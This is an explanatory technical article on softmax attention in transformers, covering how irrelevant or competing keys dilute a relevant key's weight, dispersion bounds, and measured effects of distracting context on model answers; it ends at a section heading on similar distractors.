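# Softmax attention weights and their sensitivity to irrelevant and adversarial keys

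## How attention scores become weights, and why none of them is zero

Softmax attention is the step in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many vision models, mixes information from different parts of its input. The network computes a score for each part, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that total one, and takes a weighted average. Since softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero, irrelevant material always receives some share of the average, and in a long input many small shares can add up to most of it. The weights also have a fixed total, so an item with a high enough score takes nearly all the weight from everything else, and an attacker who controls part of the input can try to plant such an item. Researchers have measured both effects in trained models and have proposed changes to the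 softmax or to the components around it.

### Queries, keys and values

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision model works on small patches of an image. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, which each layer then updates in turn. The standard design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), whose base translation model used vectors of 512 numbers and had six layers on the input side and six on the output side.

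Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, eight in that model. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each, called the query, key and value. The head uses a token's query to search for other tokens, matches its key against other tokens' queries, and uses its value as the content the token contributes. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with each key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key, here √64 = 8, to get the score, which many papers call a logit.

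The division keeps scores in a usable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance equal to the number of entries in each, so with 64 entries it is typically about 8 away from zero. Dividing by 8 reduces that distance to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large scores would push the softmax into a region where training signals become extremely small.

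The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's existing vector. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

### The softmax and a running example

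Write s_1, …, s_n for the scores of n keys against one query. The softmax gives key i the weight

a_i = exp(s_i / T) / (exp(s_1 / T) + … + exp(s_n / T)).

T is the temperature, a positive number that divides the scores; in standard attention it is 1. A lower temperature increases the differences between scores, which concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring keys. A normaliser is any function that turns a row of scores into weights, and the softmax is the usual choice.

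Suppose one of ten keys is relevant to the query and scores 6, while the other nine are irrelevant and score 0. An irrelevant key is one whose value doesn't help with the query, though nobody chose it to do harm. An adversarial key is one that somebody has shaped to draw weight and change the output. The exponential of 6 is 403.4 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the relevant key gets a weight of 403.4 / 412.4, or 97.8%. If the context grows to 1,000 keys, with one scoring 6 and 999 scoring 0, the relevant key's weight drops to 403.4 / 1,402.4, or 28.8%.

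| | 10 keys | 1,000 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 412.4 | 1,402.4 |
| Weight of the relevant key | 97.8% | 28.8% |
| Weight of each irrelevant key | 0.24% | 0.071% |
| Weight of all irrelevant keys together | 2.2% | 71.2% |

The margin, meaning the relevant key's score minus a competing key's score, is 6 in both columns. Only the number of competing keys differs. Temperature T divides the margin. In the 1,000-key context, the effective margin is 12 at T = 0.5, and the relevant key gets 99.4% of the weight. At T = 2 the effective margin is 3, and the relevant key gets 2.0%.

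### What the formula guarantees

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every weight is positive. Lowering a key's score shrinks its weight but never to zero. If one of the nine irrelevant keys in the short context scored −6 instead of 0, its weight would still be about 0.0006%.

The weights sum to one because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. A head's output is therefore a convex combination, or weighted average, of the value vectors, and it always lies within their convex hull. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, described this hull as a cage. They proved that no such average can represent "exclusive or" by itself, although several heads and layers together can. They also observed that scores are close to zero when training begins, so an untrained head takes nearly a plain average of all the values. With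 1,000 keys, each would then get about 0.1% of the weight. The weights must sum to one even when no key is relevant, so trained heads often place much of the weight on an attention sink, a token with little content, usually the first.

Dividing one weight by another cancels the denominator:

a_i / a_j = exp((s_i − s_j) / T).

The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. In the running example, the relevant key outweighs each irrelevant key by a factor of 403 whether there are ten keys or a thousand. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the weights unchanged. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, used this to show that the key bias, a learned constant vector that many transformers add to every key, is redundant. This bias shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount. When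 the researchers replaced the key biases of a trained RoBERTa model with random numbers between −5 and 5, its accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences stayed at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query biases cut accuracy to 70.1%, and doing it to the value biases cut it to 49.1%, which is chance level for a two-way choice.

The effect of one extra key also has an exact form. Let Z be the sum of exponentials over the old keys and e the exponential of the new key's score. The new key's weight is a = e / (Z + e). Each old weight had Z as its denominator and now has Z + e, so it shrinks by the factor Z / (Z + e), which is 1 − a. Hence

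output_new = (1 − a) output_old + a v_new,

where v_new is the new key's value. The newcomer takes the same fraction from every old key and leaves their proportions to one another as they were. Add an eleventh key with score 0 to the short context, and it receives 0.24%, while the relevant key slips from 97.8% to 97.6%. With a score of 6 the new key draws level with the relevant one at 49.4% each. With a score of 12 it holds 99.7%, and almost nothing of the old output survives.

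The same rule covers a block of keys if a is the block's joint weight and v_new is the weighted average of its values. The 990 keys that separate the short context from the long one take 70.6% of the weight, which leaves 29.4% of the original 97.8%, or the 28.8% in the table. Subtracting output_old from both sides gives the change in the output, a (v_new − output_old), so a key changes the output only to the extent that it has weight and its value differs from output_old. This is exact for a single head with everything else held fixed. In a whole network, an added token also changes the vectors of the tokens after it, and therefore the queries, keys and values of later layers.

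### Why training does not push irrelevant scores to minus infinity

An irrelevant key with a score of minus infinity would get no weight at all, and one at −50 would get so little that nobody could tell the difference. Training nevertheless leaves most scores much closer together than that. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, fed a source file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and recorded the score spread of every head, the highest score in a row minus the lowest. In the 2-billion-parameter model the spread averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In the 7-billion-parameter model it averaged 5.82, with extremes of 0.09 and 32.74. One file is a thin sample, but the averages sit right beside the margin of 6 in the running example. (The paper's main result is a proof that with bounded scores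 every weight falls towards zero as keys multiply, an effect known as dispersion.)

Part of the reason is that scores are products of finite vectors. Veličković and colleagues bound the spread by a product of the lengths of the incoming vectors and the largest stretching factors of the query and key matrices, so a head can separate its scores widely only by growing large parameters. They suggest that any noise in the training labels discourages such growth. Their other suggested explanation lies in the derivative of the softmax. By the quotient rule, at temperature 1, a small change in score j changes weight i at the rate

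a_i (1[i=j] − a_j),

where 1[i=j] equals 1 if i and j are the same key and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the values and adding up over all keys shows how the head's output responds to score j: at the rate a_j (v_j − output). Training adjusts a score through this response, and the response is proportional to the weight the key already has.

So the pressure on an irrelevant key fades as the key loses weight. In the ten-key context an irrelevant key at score 0 has a weight of 0.24%. At −6 its weight is about 400 times smaller, and so is the signal that would push it lower still. If everything else stayed fixed, plain gradient descent would need about 2.7 times as many steps for each further unit of score as for the one before. (Optimisers that rescale small gradients, as most in current use do, soften this, but they cannot amplify a signal for one key without regard to all the others that share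 the same matrices.)

A head that becomes very sharp loses the ability to learn, because when one weight is nearly 1 and the others nearly 0, every entry of the derivative is close to zero, even for the relevant key. Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LUCID* with a one-layer, single-head transformer. They first trained it to copy sequences of ten digits, a task on which the loss is lowest when each position attends only to itself. During this training, the off-diagonal derivatives, which link one key's score to another key's weight, shrank about a thousandfold. Then, without resetting the network, they switched the task to running averages, which require weight on all earlier positions. The loss stayed high because almost no gradient could pass through the saturated softmax. The experiment isolates the mechanism, but the network was tiny and the change of task abrupt,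 so it doesn't show how often saturation limits learning in large models.

### Where exact zeros do occur

Softmax weights are never zero if the scores are finite and the arithmetic is exact, but in practice neither condition always holds. A mask sets some scores to minus infinity, and exp(−∞) is zero, so the masked keys drop out of the sum. The causal mask removes every later token this way. However, masking requires specifying in advance which positions to exclude, and the causal mask excludes positions only by their order, so it doesn't remove an irrelevant sentence earlier in the text.

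On a computer, rounding can turn a very small weight into exactly zero. Standard software first subtracts the row's highest score from every score, which prevents overly large numbers and leaves the weights unchanged. Whether an exponential rounds to zero therefore depends on how far its score lies below the row's maximum. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, the exponential of −103.28, and ordinary rounding gives zero for scores more than about 104 below the maximum. The widest spread in the Gemma measurements is 32.74, which corresponds to a factor of about 10⁻¹⁴, far above that limit.

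In models that use ALiBi (attention with linear biases), some weights do become zero. ALiBi encodes word order by subtracting from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens, with a different slope for each head. The penalty grows without bound, so at some distance the exponential underflows, meaning that it becomes too small for the number format and turns into zero. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026), which first reported the problem, puts the thresholds at −103.28 for 32-bit numbers and −92.19 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. In its calculations, which assume query–key scores of zero, the steepest head of the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model gives zero weight to tokens 124 or more positions back. The corresponding distances are 104 for MPT and 95 for Falcon-RW, while the flattest heads give nonzero weight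 to tokens over a distance of 22,358. (These distances match a penalty of about 87, where such small numbers begin to lose precision; with −92.19 the BLOOM figure would be 131.) For a query at position 2,048, an average of 35.6% of the weights underflow across the heads of a 16-head layer. Measurements in the three trained models closely followed the calculated curve.

The zeros mattered very little. Schröder and colleagues trained models of 148 million parameters, with five runs per variant, and in one variant clamped the penalty at −87 so that it could not cause underflow. On a retrieval test, in which a model must find one planted item in a long text, the score within the training length was 0.65 for ordinary ALiBi and 0.64 with clamping. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most 0.3 points. The shape of the penalty mattered much more. Replacing the linear penalty with a logarithmic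 one, and choosing new slopes to suit, raised the retrieval score beyond the training length from 0.13 to 0.67.

This is what we would expect from the update rule, since a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰ and a weight of zero yield practically the same output. They could still differ in training, because a tiny weight passes back a little gradient and a zero weight passes back none. Schröder and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

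### In what sense the weights are probabilities

The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over positions in the context. The head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these probabilities, without sampling any position. A weight of 97.8% does not mean that the key has a 97.8% chance of being relevant, because the weights are not calibrated during training to match how often keys are relevant. *OmniTrace* (2026), a method for tracing generated text back to its sources, uses the more modest reading that each head distributes one unit of weight over positions. It averages the weights over the heads in the last third of the layers and scores each source by the total weight it receives.

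This calculation closely resembles kernel regression, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity at one point by averaging the known quantities at other points, each weighted by how similar its point is to the first. In attention, the query is the first point, the keys are the other points, the values are the known quantities, and the exponential of the score measures similarity. Duvvuri and colleagues build on this view. The exponential of a dot product is itself a dot product of two much longer vectors, and it is always positive, so no two keys are at right angles in that larger space, and a query that matches one key also matches all the others slightly.

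### Why weight is not influence

Each key adds its weight multiplied by its value vector to the output, and these vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a value of length 1. In GPT-2 models trained for that work, tokens with little weight could have very long value vectors.

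Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model that learns by filling in missing words. They recorded each attention weight and the length of the corresponding value after the layer's output matrix. Earlier studies had found that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's values were short. Across 35 million cases, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, against −0.06 for ordinary words. The large weights and short values largely cancelled, so the separator contributed little. A head can therefore perform a no-op, outputting almost nothing, even though its weights must sum to one.

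Differences in the lengths of value vectors can offset only limited differences in attention scores. In the BERT head with the most variation, the longest value vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest, enough to offset a score difference of 2.6. Offsetting a difference of 6 would require a ratio of 403.

The effect of irrelevant keys also depends on the directions of their values. Suppose that in the 1,000-key example all the values have length 1 and the irrelevant ones point in independent random directions. The irrelevant values hold 71.2% of the weight but mostly cancel, so their weighted sum has a typical length of only 0.02, against 0.29 for the relevant value. The damage then comes from the relevant value's reduced contribution. If the irrelevant values all point in the same direction, they add up to a length of 0.71.

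In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, with a single attention layer on top. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and for many inputs very different weights gave practically the same prediction. In one negative film review, shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from swapped weights. They argued that the substitutes had been built separately for each input, without the network that computes the weights, and that the existence of another explanation does not refute the first. On some of the datasets, equal weights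 for all words did about as well as learned ones, which makes those datasets a poor test of either view. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews it reached an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.905, compared with 0.863 for equal weights and 0.700 for adversarial weights that they had trained to be consistent across inputs. But on one medical dataset, the adversarial weights did just as well as the learned ones.

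Later work tested the question in transformers by intervention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of several small language models. The weight on those tokens rose by 16–24%, but predictions showed no effect in GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and early signs of harm in a larger LLaMA. They confirmed the shift in weight only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, and the LLaMA tests used just two random seeds each. The finding is suggestive at best, though it fits the view that changing the weights uniformly across heads ignores how particular heads use them.

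Averaging over heads loses the same information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry defined a passage's influence in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) as the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the passage is removed. Plain averages of attention weights predicted this poorly for one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. They learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples, with 32 trial deletions in each. The reweighted sum predicted influence about as well as methods that make many deletions for every new text. So the weights do carry the information, but some heads carry much more of it than others.

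In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) traced the influence of tokens through the layers. They replaced tokens one at a time in prompts for four Qwen and Llama models and compared the change in the answer with scores computed from the attention weights. The strength of the strongest single path from a token to the answer, judged by its weights layer by layer, had a rank correlation of 0.52–0.68 with the measured effect. Scores that add up all paths mostly tracked a token's position. Softmax weights are positive, so every path from an earlier token adds to its score, and a 28-layer model has 28 paths from the token just before the answer position but about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back.

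## How added keys dilute the weight of a relevant one

In the running example, the relevant key gets 97.8% of the weight among 10 keys and 28.8% among 1,000. The general formula comes from dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the relevant key's exponential. If the relevant key outscores each of the other n − 1 keys by a margin m, its weight at temperature 1 is

a = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−m)).

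Each irrelevant key adds e^(−m) to the denominator. At a margin of 6 that is about 0.0025, so 403 irrelevant keys together match the relevant one. Solving for m gives the margin that a chosen weight requires, with log as the natural logarithm:

m = log(n − 1) + log(a / (1 − a)).

| Keys in the context | Weight of the relevant key at margin 6 | Margin needed for 50% | Margin needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
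| 100 | 80% | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 13.8 | 16.0 |

To hold the weight steady, the margin must grow like log n, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, for every tenfold increase in the number of keys. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call the effect score dilution and prove that a relevant key outscoring every competitor by at least the margin above gets at least the weight a.

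A trained head's matrices are fixed, so its margins do not grow by 2.3 when a user pastes in a text ten times as long. Training for very large margins from the start would widen the range of scores, and *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a wider range makes the softmax more sensitive to small changes in its input, which weakens the paper's guarantees on how fast training converges.

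### Near misses and random variation

The running example is a mild case, because all the irrelevant keys score 0. Bansal and colleagues also prove that if k competing keys score within Δ of the relevant one, its weight is at most 1 / (1 + k e^(−Δ)). If ten of the 999 irrelevant keys, 1% of the context, scored 5 instead of 0, the relevant key's weight would fall from 28.8% to 14.0%.

Real scores vary, and this variation lowers the relevant key's weight. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) and *Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts* (2026) both treat irrelevant scores as draws from a normal distribution, a common simplification. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is σ, the average exponential is e^(σ²/2) instead of 1, because the exponential curves upwards and high scores add more to the denominator than low scores take away. To keep the same weight, the relevant key's margin over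 the average irrelevant key must then grow by a further σ²/2. With 1,000 keys and a relevant score of 6, the relevant weight drops from 28.8% at σ = 0 to about 20% at σ = 1 and about 5% at σ = 2.

Variation also lets a single irrelevant key outscore the relevant one. At σ = 2, the chance that at least one irrelevant key scores above 6 is 12% among 99 of them and 74% among 999. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) use this effect to prove a theorem. They assume that a model does no better than some base rate whenever the relevant weight falls below a threshold. Since the highest of N normal scores grows like σ√(2 log N), accuracy must fall to the base rate unless the margin grows at least that fast. This is a minimum requirement, because it counts only the highest-scoring irrelevant key. Counting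 all of them requires a margin of about log N + σ²/2, which is never less than σ√(2 log N).

So the requirement depends on how the competing scores are arranged. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, give a general rule. For every distance t below the top score, they divide the logarithm of the number of keys within that distance by t. The largest result is roughly the factor by which the scores must be multiplied before the top key stands out. In the running example this factor is log(1,000) / 6 = 1.15, which does bring the relevant key to 50%. With the ten near misses it is log(11) / 1 = 2.4, and the other 989 keys no longer affect it. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) uses a probabilistic model of the keys and similarly finds that the critical sharpness depends only on the keys closest to the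 query.

This explains why theorists have derived different growth rates. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved that the factor must grow like log n in a simplified model. Hayase and Karakida attribute that rate to the model's assumption that all competing keys score the same distance below the top one. Normally distributed scores give √(log n). Hayase and Karakida found that the factor grew like log n raised to a power between 1.7 and 2.3 in the attention scores of Qwen-7B-Chat, on texts beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens. The power was between 0.5 and 0.7 in a 124-million-parameter GPT model on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. They measured distances from the highest-scoring key in each row, which may not be a relevant one, so the figures describe how crowded the top of a row is, not how well the model retrieves.

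### Why bounded scores force every weight towards zero

Suppose all n scores lie between a lowest value s_min and a highest value s_max, and write δ for the score spread, s_max − s_min. The numerator of any weight is at most exp(s_max / T), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(s_min / T). Hence

a_i ≤ exp(s_max / T) / (n exp(s_min / T)) = e^(δ/T) / n.

Swapping the two bounds gives a_i ≥ e^(−δ/T) / n. If δ and T stay fixed while n grows, both limits on a_i shrink in proportion to 1/n, so even the most relevant key cannot keep a constant share of the weight. This is the dispersion lemma of Veličković and colleagues.

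The lemma takes bounded scores as given. Their theorem derives the bounds from the design of the transformer, and it needs several assumptions.

A language model has a fixed list of tokens, so its input vectors are finite in number and therefore bounded. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to any bounded set of inputs, which covers image patches, and shows that it can fail when the inputs are unbounded. For example, if the j-th key scores −2 log j, its exponential is 1/j². These exponentials sum to π²/6 over infinitely many keys, so the first key keeps more than 60% of the weight however many keys follow. ALiBi's distance penalties have the same effect. In the steepest head of a 16-head layer, ALiBi lowers the score by about 0.7 per position of distance, so if the query–key scores are all zero, a token keeps about 51% of its weight on itself however long the sequence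 is.

A continuous function maps a closed, bounded set to another closed, bounded set. An attention head's output stays within the convex hull of its values, so adding tokens cannot move it outside the bounds on those values. After a fixed number of continuous layers, the queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay within bounds that do not depend on the number of tokens, n. This argument does not apply if a layer's output can jump suddenly.

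Dilution assumes a fixed temperature T above zero. If T falls as the number of keys n grows, e^(δ/T) rises and can cancel the 1/n, which is why some methods scale the scores by log n. At T = 0 the head picks the highest-scoring key, but large transformers tend to train poorly that way.

The n in the formula is the number of keys the head attends to. If a head attends only to a fixed number of neighbours, its weights do not disperse, as Tran and colleagues prove for window attention.

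Attention weights can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, even without the exponential. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exponential with any smooth, positive function F that does not depend on n. On a bounded range of scores, F has a largest value and a smallest value above zero, so every weight lies between C₁/n and C₂/n, where the constants C₁ and C₂ depend on F. Tran and colleagues need only continuity, and their version includes linear attention, which omits the exponential and requires less computation. A normaliser can avoid this dilution only if it takes the length into account, allows weights of exactly zero, or does not divide by a shared total.

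Dispersion eventually produces wrong answers. For example, a network may be asked for the largest item in a context with one large item and n − 1 copies of a smaller one. Once the large item's weight is too small for the number format to register, the head's output is identical to its output for a context with only the smaller item, so a network that relies on that output alone must get one of the two contexts wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a network with a single head and sketch the argument for deep transformers.

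### Measurements in trained networks

Veličković and colleagues observed dispersion in a small network with one attention head. Each item in a set had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. The attention weights were concentrated at the training sizes and closer to equal on larger sets.

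Dilution causes only part of the decline. The priorities always come from the same range, so the highest ones are closer together in larger sets. The top two differ by about 0.06 on average among 16 items and by 0.00006 among 16,384. The experiment therefore adds keys and shrinks the margin at the same time, much as near-duplicate passages would in a long document.

Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its weight. In the running example, the entropy with 10 keys equals that of equal weights over 1.2 keys, and with 1,000 keys, that of equal weights over 250. In the same paper, Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a sequence and found that the entropy of the heads in its first block rose as the sequence grew. This fits the theory but is weak evidence by itself, because a longer sequence also raises the highest possible entropy, and nothing shows that Gemma relies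 on those heads to find the maximum.

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The model had to classify 20 points close to a single sample of one class, which was placed among up to 15,000 samples of other classes. The paper compared checkpoints that had trained for the same number of steps with different ways of scaling the attention scores. With plain softmax, attention entropy rose and accuracy fell as the number of other samples grew, while the best length-aware scaling kept accuracy at 100%. The 20 points never moved, so the drop in accuracy with plain softmax points to dilution.

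Bansal and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B logs of bank transactions with one planted error and measured the attention weight on the erroneous entry, averaged over all layers and heads. The prediction in the table below treats the entry as a single key and fixes the margin at 6.1, chosen to match the first row.

| Tokens in the log | Measured weight | Weight predicted at a constant margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
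| 512 | 46% | 46% | 36% |
| 2,536 | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| 5,120 | 11% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 9,560 | 4% | 4% | 1% |

The agreement is close for such a crude model, and a second task, finding a bug in program code, showed a similar fall, from 64% at 512 tokens to 12% at 10,000. The percentages themselves deserve some caution, because an average of 46% over every head is surprisingly high given how much weight trained heads tend to put on attention sinks.

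In a further test, Bansal and colleagues adjusted only the query matrices, using a few training steps on the given log. At 9,560 tokens, this raised the weight on the error from 4% to 25% and accuracy from 1% to 8.4%, so restoring weight helps. But the adjusted model found only 14.4% of errors at 2,536 tokens with 41% of its weight on the error, while the original model found 36% at 512 tokens with 46% of its weight there, so longer logs must also make the task harder in some other way.

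Mudarisov and colleagues asked how many tokens a head can single out at once. They ran chapters of *War and Peace* through the 144 heads of GPT-2 and added up the vectors of the N highest-weighted tokens, each multiplied by its weight. Then they measured the total distance from this sum to the weighted vectors of all the remaining tokens, and compared it with the distance expected for N tokens picked at random. Once N reached about 60 of 1,024 tokens, or 6%, the two distances were no longer statistically distinguishable. They also measured the share of selected tokens that lay closer to the sum than any token outside the selection. This share fell until N reached about 16, then levelled off between 70% and 85%.

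The 6% figure is a rough guide. With a larger sample, the test might have found a difference at a higher N, where it found none. The measure also uses the tokens' embeddings rather than the value vectors that a head averages, and it does not measure whether the selected tokens are relevant.

### How far the limits reach

The theorem holds once the context is long enough, and the required length depends on the score spread. Including the top key's own exponential in the denominator tightens the upper limit on a weight to 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−δ)). This is the formula for the relevant key's weight, with the spread in place of the margin. At Gemma 2B's average spread of 5.69, a head can give any one of 4,000 keys at most 6.9% of the weight. The head with the widest spread, 14.78, could give one key 99.8%, so the theorem hardly restricts it. To give one of the 4,000 keys half the weight, a head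 needs a spread of at least 8.3, about 1.3 standard deviations above Gemma's average.

These are ceilings, which a head reaches only if every other key is at the bottom of the range. At a million keys, the ceiling is 0.03% for the average spread and still 72% for the widest, if the spread stays the same. Dispersion therefore already affects the typical Gemma head but is unlikely to affect the sharpest ones soon.

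Tran and colleagues suggest that the effect sets in much later in vision models. They compare e^(5.69), or about 295, for Gemma with the same ratio in the vision model MILA, which averaged 280,000. The two averages differ in kind, though, because the Gemma figure is the exponential of an average spread, which is lower than an average of exponentials. The largest ratios are close, at 2.6 million for Gemma and 3.2 million for MILA.

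Irrelevant values that point in independent random directions also mostly cancel. If all values have length 1, the sum of n − 1 of them grows only like √(n − 1), so the relevant value contributes more to the output than the rest combined as long as e^m exceeds √(n − 1). This halves the required margin to about ½ log n. At a margin of 6 among 10,000 keys, the relevant value gets only 3.9% of the weight, but its contribution is still four times as long as that of the irrelevant values combined. It becomes the shorter of the two only beyond about 160,000 keys. Values from text about one subject are unlikely to point in such varied directions, so the required margin probably lies between ½ log n and log n.

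A transformer can also filter in stages. If a text of a million keys is divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, one layer can pick out the relevant key within its block and the next can pick out the relevant block. With a margin of 8 at each step, the relevant value keeps 75% of the weight per step, or 56% overall. One head choosing among all million keys at the same margin would give it 0.3%. The total margin needed still grows with the logarithm of a million, but it is split equally between the two layers.

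This kind of filtering also has limits. Ghaffari and colleagues show that a filter that passes K of N candidates replaces N with K in their bound, but adds the probability that the filter discards the relevant candidate. In a model with a causal mask, tokens before the question cannot attend to it, so the early stages must filter them using general features of the text. Intermediate reasoning tokens come after the question and can attend to it, but Bansal and colleagues prove for a single layer that a generated token carries the relevant value only in proportion to its attention weight on that value.

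Dispersion in one layer does not necessarily carry over to the next. If a layer with no causal mask and no residual connection (the step that adds a head's output to the token's existing vector) disperses completely, every token comes out with the same vector, and all later layers can only average. Real language models have both a causal mask and residual connections, so their tokens stay distinct, and Veličković and colleagues note that later layers can widen the spread again.

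Current models do retrieve items from very long contexts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two models that combine attention with another type of layer, covers tests with up to 361,000 tokens. At that length, the relevant key needs a margin of 12.8 to get half the weight. That is within the widest spread in Gemma 2B, so a few sharp heads could be enough. The report finds dilution, with nearly flat scores across most positions, but the highest score is clearly above the rest. The formula is exact for any single head, and it implies that the head needs a larger margin as competitors accumulate, especially those that score close to the relevant key, but not that retrieval must fail in a long text.

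The same report shows how crowded the lower scores can be. It tested storing keys and values as 8-bit numbers, which saves memory, on banking conversations of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The total weight stayed within 1% of its original value, but the keys had only 35 to 80 distinct score levels, with 60 to 120 keys on each. An attention head with these scores can still find a key that stands out from the rest, but it cannot rank keys that share a level.

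## What irrelevant text does to a model's answers

The dilution formula gives the weight that a relevant key loses as the context grows, but a lower weight need not change a model's answer. Freda Shi and colleagues ran the first controlled test of how irrelevant text affects answers in 2023, by adding irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), one such sentence could substantially lower accuracy, even on problems that the models solved without it. Worked examples containing irrelevant text made the models more robust, as did self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one.

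Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, extended the test to many distractors. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, starts from a graph of quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on each campus, in which one path leads to the answer. The researchers create distractors by adding sentences about quantities that are not on that path, and a program checks every step of the model's solution. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got all the steps right in 43% of cases with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1's score fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less.

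Each sentence added in GSM-DC makes the prompt longer and can move the relevant text further from the question. It also adds keys that each take a little attention weight, and some of them may closely match the query. Softmax directly accounts for the weight the relevant text loses, whether it goes to many weak keys or a few strong ones, but not for effects of position or length itself. Later experiments vary some of these factors while holding others fixed.

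### Many unrelated tokens

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, varied the text surrounding the evidence while keeping the prompt's length and the evidence's position fixed. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is" using one statement in the context. With random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 96–100% of the codes right at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three other small models did about as well up to 4,000 tokens, while a fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048. Ghaffari and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B always returned a planted code as they raised the number of unrelated sentences from 100 to 400.

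Unrelated tokens may still dilute the evidence in these tests without changing the answers much, because a model seems to need only a certain share of the attention weight on the evidence. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu found that the probability of the right code barely changed until the weight on the evidence fell to about 35%, then dropped steeply. In the running example, the relevant key's weight falls below 35% at about 750 keys. Among 32,000 keys, a head needs a margin of about 9.8 to keep the weight above 35%. A few sharp heads can reach that margin, especially against random words.

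Dilution should do more harm when the evidence gets a low attention score. NoLiMa, a retrieval test from 2025, lowers that score by avoiding shared words between the question and the evidence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the context states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering test in the same comparison, each model started at about 85% and lost about 10 points. The contrast is consistent with dilution doing more harm when the evidence scores only slightly above the irrelevant text, though the two tests differ in more than their wording.

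### Distractors that resemble the target

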